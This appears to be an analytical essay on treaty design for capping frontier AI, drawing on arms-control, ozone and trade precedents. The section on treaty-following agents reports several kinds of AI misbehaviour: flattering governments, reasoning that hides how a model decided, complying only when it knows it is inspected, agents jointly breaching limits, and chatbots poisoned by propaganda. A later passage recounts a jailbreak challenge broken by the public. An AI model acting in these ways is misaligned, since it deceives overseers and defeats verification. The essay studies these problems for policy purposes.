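Treaty drafters can make it harder for a government to escape a limit on AI's general ability while claiming to comply. Treaties on chemical weapons, the ozone layer, trade and the sea contain rules that do this, with mixed results. Most of these rules take away some freedom that governments like to keep.

### Banning by purpose

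Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (published on the website of the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate) treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. The definition does not depend on a list of chemicals. A laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but a government could not justify holding ten tons for that purpose.

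The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what inspectors monitor. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model UN conference, explains that a chemical intended as a weapon is illegal even if it is on none of them. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on any schedule. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement but could not plausibly have argued that the chemical was legal. The parties added Novichok agents to the schedules the next year. The drug treaties, by contrast, generally cover a new molecule only once the CND lists it.

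Governments can still argue about which purposes are allowed. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and the gas killed more than 100 hostages. Governments then disagreed for years about whether the law enforcement exception covers such gases. In 2021 the parties voted by 85 to 10 that it does not cover their use as aerosols, and Russia voted against. By the reasoning of the whaling judgment, a vote that Russia opposed cannot show that all the parties agree, so Russia may not have to accept it.

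An AI treaty could use the same structure. Suppose it banned systems able to copy themselves without permission, except in types and quantities consistent with safety research. A laboratory could keep one such system on an isolated computer, but a company running 10,000 copies in its data centres could not claim they were for safety research. Inspectors could use a compute threshold to decide where to look, but a developer below it could still be breaking the ban. The presumption in MIRI's draft applies only against developers who break the training limits.

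A rule based on purpose would leave developers uncertain, because they can calculate whether a training run will pass 10^24 FLOP but not whether foreign inspectors will believe their account of what the model is for. Purpose is also a poorer test for AI than for nerve agents. Someone who makes sarin by the ton almost certainly means to kill, whereas a company could build an uncontrollable system while sincerely hoping to cure diseases. An AI treaty would have to base its limits on what a system can do and whether people can control it, which inspectors would find much harder to measure than a quantity of sarin.

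### Tightening a limit without ratification

Governments sometimes stretch a rule because they have no practical way to change it. In *The Modernization of Treaty Regimes*, Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice (2017) argue that this happened to the drug treaties. A few objections can block an amendment, as Bolivia found, so governments that disliked the punitive approach stayed in the system and exploited vague wording, which the paper calls "soft defection".

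The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for change. To control a new chemical, the parties adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To tighten the limit on a chemical already covered, they can adopt an adjustment under Article 2(9). They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment binds every party after six months, even those that voted against it.

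The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete phase-out by 1996. In practice, the parties have made adjustments by consensus, perhaps partly because a state that refuses to compromise knows the others could outvote it.

Changing the rules quickly would matter more for AI. The protocol's most recent amendment, which covers the gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators, took a little over two years to come into force. If a lower compute cap took that long and the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the effective compute of a legal training run would grow about 11-fold before the new cap applied. With a six-month wait, it would grow about 1.7-fold.

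An adjustment clause for AI would need to cover how operations are counted as well as the cap itself. Otherwise, a government could accept a lower cap and then change its counting method to stay under it. The clause could also let a majority of states lower the cap but require near-unanimity to raise it. The United States and China would be reluctant to let other countries outvote them on such a valuable industry. Giving each a veto would reassure them, but either could then block any reduction.

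### Forbidding reservations

The Montreal Protocol, the landmine treaty and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea all forbid reservations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them for its main articles. Such a rule can keep some states from joining. The United States objected to the sea convention's original rules on deep-sea mining, which it could not exclude by a reservation, and it still has not joined.

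A ban on reservations does little to control what a government does after it joins. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. A state can also declare how it understands a word, as the Netherlands did with "human being" in the European cloning protocol. To prevent this, an AI treaty could require each government to submit its implementing law and let the other parties object before that government received any benefits of membership. This would slow ratification, but the parties would discover their disagreements while they could still withhold those benefits.

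### Who has the last word on meaning

Parties can agree in advance that a joint body will settle what the treaty means. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, the three countries' trade ministers could issue interpretations that bound the tribunals hearing investors' claims. In 2001, after some tribunals had read the duty of "fair and equitable treatment" broadly, the ministers issued a note narrowing it. The power worked, but the governments used it to reduce their own obligations to investors.

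A high voting threshold would reduce that danger. World Trade Organization (WTO) members can adopt a binding interpretation only with a three-quarters majority, and they have never done so. In the example of 40 parties, the same rule would leave the 25 states with weak laws on "effective human oversight" five votes short of making their reading official. But the stricter states would need many more votes to make theirs official.

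A court can rule on what a treaty means even when the parties disagree. In the WTO, a member accused of breaking the rules cannot block the claim. If it loses and does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that this works because members have exchanged benefits that they can take back. States gain no comparable benefit from one another's respect for human rights, so human rights treaties rely on reports and individual complaints.

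An AI limit would be awkward to enforce the way the WTO enforces trade rules, by allowing the injured state to retaliate in equal measure. If China exceeded a compute cap, the equivalent American response would be to exceed it too, which would increase the danger. The United States would need to withhold something else, such as chips or access to its market.

Powerful states also resist courts that rule against them. The United States complained that the WTO's appeal judges were adding to what members had agreed, and it blocked new appointments until the appeal body stopped working in December 2019. A losing member can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the case unresolved. The sea convention lets one party take many disputes to arbitration without the other's cooperation, but a state can exclude disputes about military activities. China refused to accept a tribunal's 2016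 ruling against most of its claims in the South China Sea.

Court cases are also slow. Australia waited almost four years for its whaling judgment. An AI treaty would need a court that could order a government to pause a project within weeks, before deciding whether the project was legal. The sea convention's tribunal has issued temporary orders in about a month.

### Does enforcement make a difference?

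Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every quantitative study of whether a treaty among more than two countries had worked. According to Hoffman's account on Democracy Without Borders, the team spent ten years on the project and went through 24,096 records to find 224 such studies. They pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Because the studies measured things as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty.

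Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. They found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. The main trade agreement of the period, which was not about children, was associated with less child labour.

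The team also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, possibly because negotiators had weakened the text to get everyone's agreement.

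These findings are a warning against an AI treaty that relies on reports and good faith. They are less conclusive about enforcement, because states may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to obey, a problem Downs and colleagues raised about compliance in general. The averages also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that restricts trade in controlled chemicals with non-member states. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, an article calling for accountability under the Pandemic Agreement, cites research finding that several mechanisms have secured compliance even with soft agreements.

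The synthesis also did not test whether any design feature prevents reinterpretation. A government that reinterprets a treaty denies breaching it, so sanctions would be of little use unless someone else had the authority to reject its interpretation.

### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build AI agents that carry out instructions loyally but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. This is meant to prevent some breaches, whereas enforcement punishes a government after it breaks a treaty. The article argues that without this safeguard, agents might help a government cheat in ways that human officials would refuse or leak to the press. Other states would also find it hard to tell whether a government had ordered a violation or its agent had acted alone.

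Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and an official asks an AI agent to start a run of 3 × 10^24 8-bit operations. A government lawyer has advised that an 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a FLOP, which would put the run at 0.75 × 10^24 FLOP, below the cap. Under the proposal, the agent would find the relevant clause, consider its plausible readings and look up any rulings by a body the treaty names. It would then estimate how likely the run is to breach the treaty, and refuse if that probability exceeded the legal risk the treaty allows. If a tribunal had already ruled that 8-bit operations count in full, the agent would refuse regardless of the lawyer's advice.

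The agent would first have to be competent at legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading student competition in international law. Judges gave them average to superior scores but criticised their legal analysis. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so competence is probably not the main obstacle.

A model's honesty is harder to establish. Its written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested chatbots on customary law, the chatbots described the correct method but had not followed it. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which here would mean telling a government that its plan is legal. A model that recognises when it is being tested might follow the treaty only during inspections.

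Because later practice counts in interpreting a treaty, a government could also flood the internet with false accounts of how states apply it. A pro-Russian network known as Pravda already publishes up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and in one set of tests leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. The article suggests restricting AI agents to authenticated records. A team of agents could also break the treaty together even if each agent judged its own small task legal.

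Other states would need to verify that a government was using the agents it had promised to use. Inspectors could compare a model's files with an approved version, or agents could connect regularly to a server that audits their decisions. Either method would require access to secret military networks, the kind of intrusion the proposal was meant to reduce.

#### Who would interpret the treaty for the agent?

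An AI agent could apply the ordinary Vienna rules itself. The article finds nothing in them that excludes a machine as an interpreter, though the agent's reading would not bind anyone else. But governments would probably want agents that choose whichever defensible reading favors their own side, so American and Chinese agents could apply the same clause differently. Alternatively, a tribunal could issue rulings that every agent must follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases to give agents precedents before a real dispute arose. But the tribunal could drift from what the governments intended, and they could leave, much as the United States turned against the WTO's appeal judges.

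A tribunal would make it harder for a government's own lawyers to reinterpret the limit. But a government that controls an AI agent's files could retrain it to ignore the tribunal, or give the job to another agent or to people. The proposal would therefore help most when a government wants to comply but worries about its own officials or agents. It also focuses on agents that states use, while companies do most frontier AI development. Governments could require companies to use treaty-following agents, but each government would again write that requirement into its own law.

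### Deciding how a limit ends

A limit with no agreed way to relax it gives governments another reason to stretch its wording. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how nine treaties end, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. None specifies conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would lapse. Their provisions on ending mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

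Finke assumes a cap on training compute, accepted by the NATO countries and China, that the parties could raise in stages. A good condition for raising it would be accurate, meaning that the parties could meet it only if the danger had really fallen. They would also need to be able to verify it, it should leave them some control over their own policy, and it should resemble something that has worked before. Finke ranks accuracy highest and precedent lowest, and grades the options like this:

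| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
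| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety has the best grade for accuracy but is hard to turn into a rule for relaxing a limit. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Treaty parties that had accepted the first result would have relaxed the limit too early. Companies would also have a financial interest in meeting the condition on paper, so the parties could end up arguing about the wording of the exit condition as well as the limit.

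Finke therefore recommends that the limit apply for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

This arrangement favours governments that want the limit to end, because they could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests that the agreement of selected parties might be enough, though these would presumably include the United States and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better model because it let a majority decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent.

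#### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If a state outside the agreement that was far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started to build a data centre, the parties would want to be free to resume development before it caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period they might be too late. Four months is fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

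Under the Vienna Convention, a party can still leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A government in a hurry to leave could claim either. It would be safer for the treaty to state the right and its conditions than to let each government work them out for itself.

### Is an open exit better than a quiet breach?

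Strict rules keep some states out of a treaty and may push others to break it. Several treaties have survived by openly allowing exceptions. Bolivia's reservation on coca left the rest of its drug obligations in place. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, a party can enter a reservation for a species within 90 days of its listing, and other parties treat it as a non-party for that species only.

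The Montreal Protocol has a committee that deals with states that fall behind. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop using CFCs on time. The parties agreed on a later schedule, foreign donors paid to close the factories, and Russia ended production in 2000. If Russia had instead claimed that the protocol did not cover its CFCs, the other parties would have faced a legal dispute, and the factories might have stayed open.

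These exceptions were tolerable because one country's coca chewing, or a few more years of CFC use, did limited harm. The same approach could work for a limit on models that are good at cyberattacks, with an exception for agencies testing their own defences, but not for a ban on superintelligence.

Withdrawal from such a ban would be dangerous too, but unlike a secret breach, it would give the other parties four months to offer concessions, cut off the supply of chips or prepare for the worst. Some might restart their own projects in that time, which could set off the race the treaty was meant to prevent. That risk seems preferable to learning of a project only once it has succeeded.

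Drafters could discourage withdrawal without prohibiting it. Some nuclear export agreements let the United States demand its material back if the buyer breaks certain commitments. An AI treaty could similarly require a departing state to return or disable the chips it had imported as a member. This would deter a country that buys its chips abroad much more than one that designs or makes its own.
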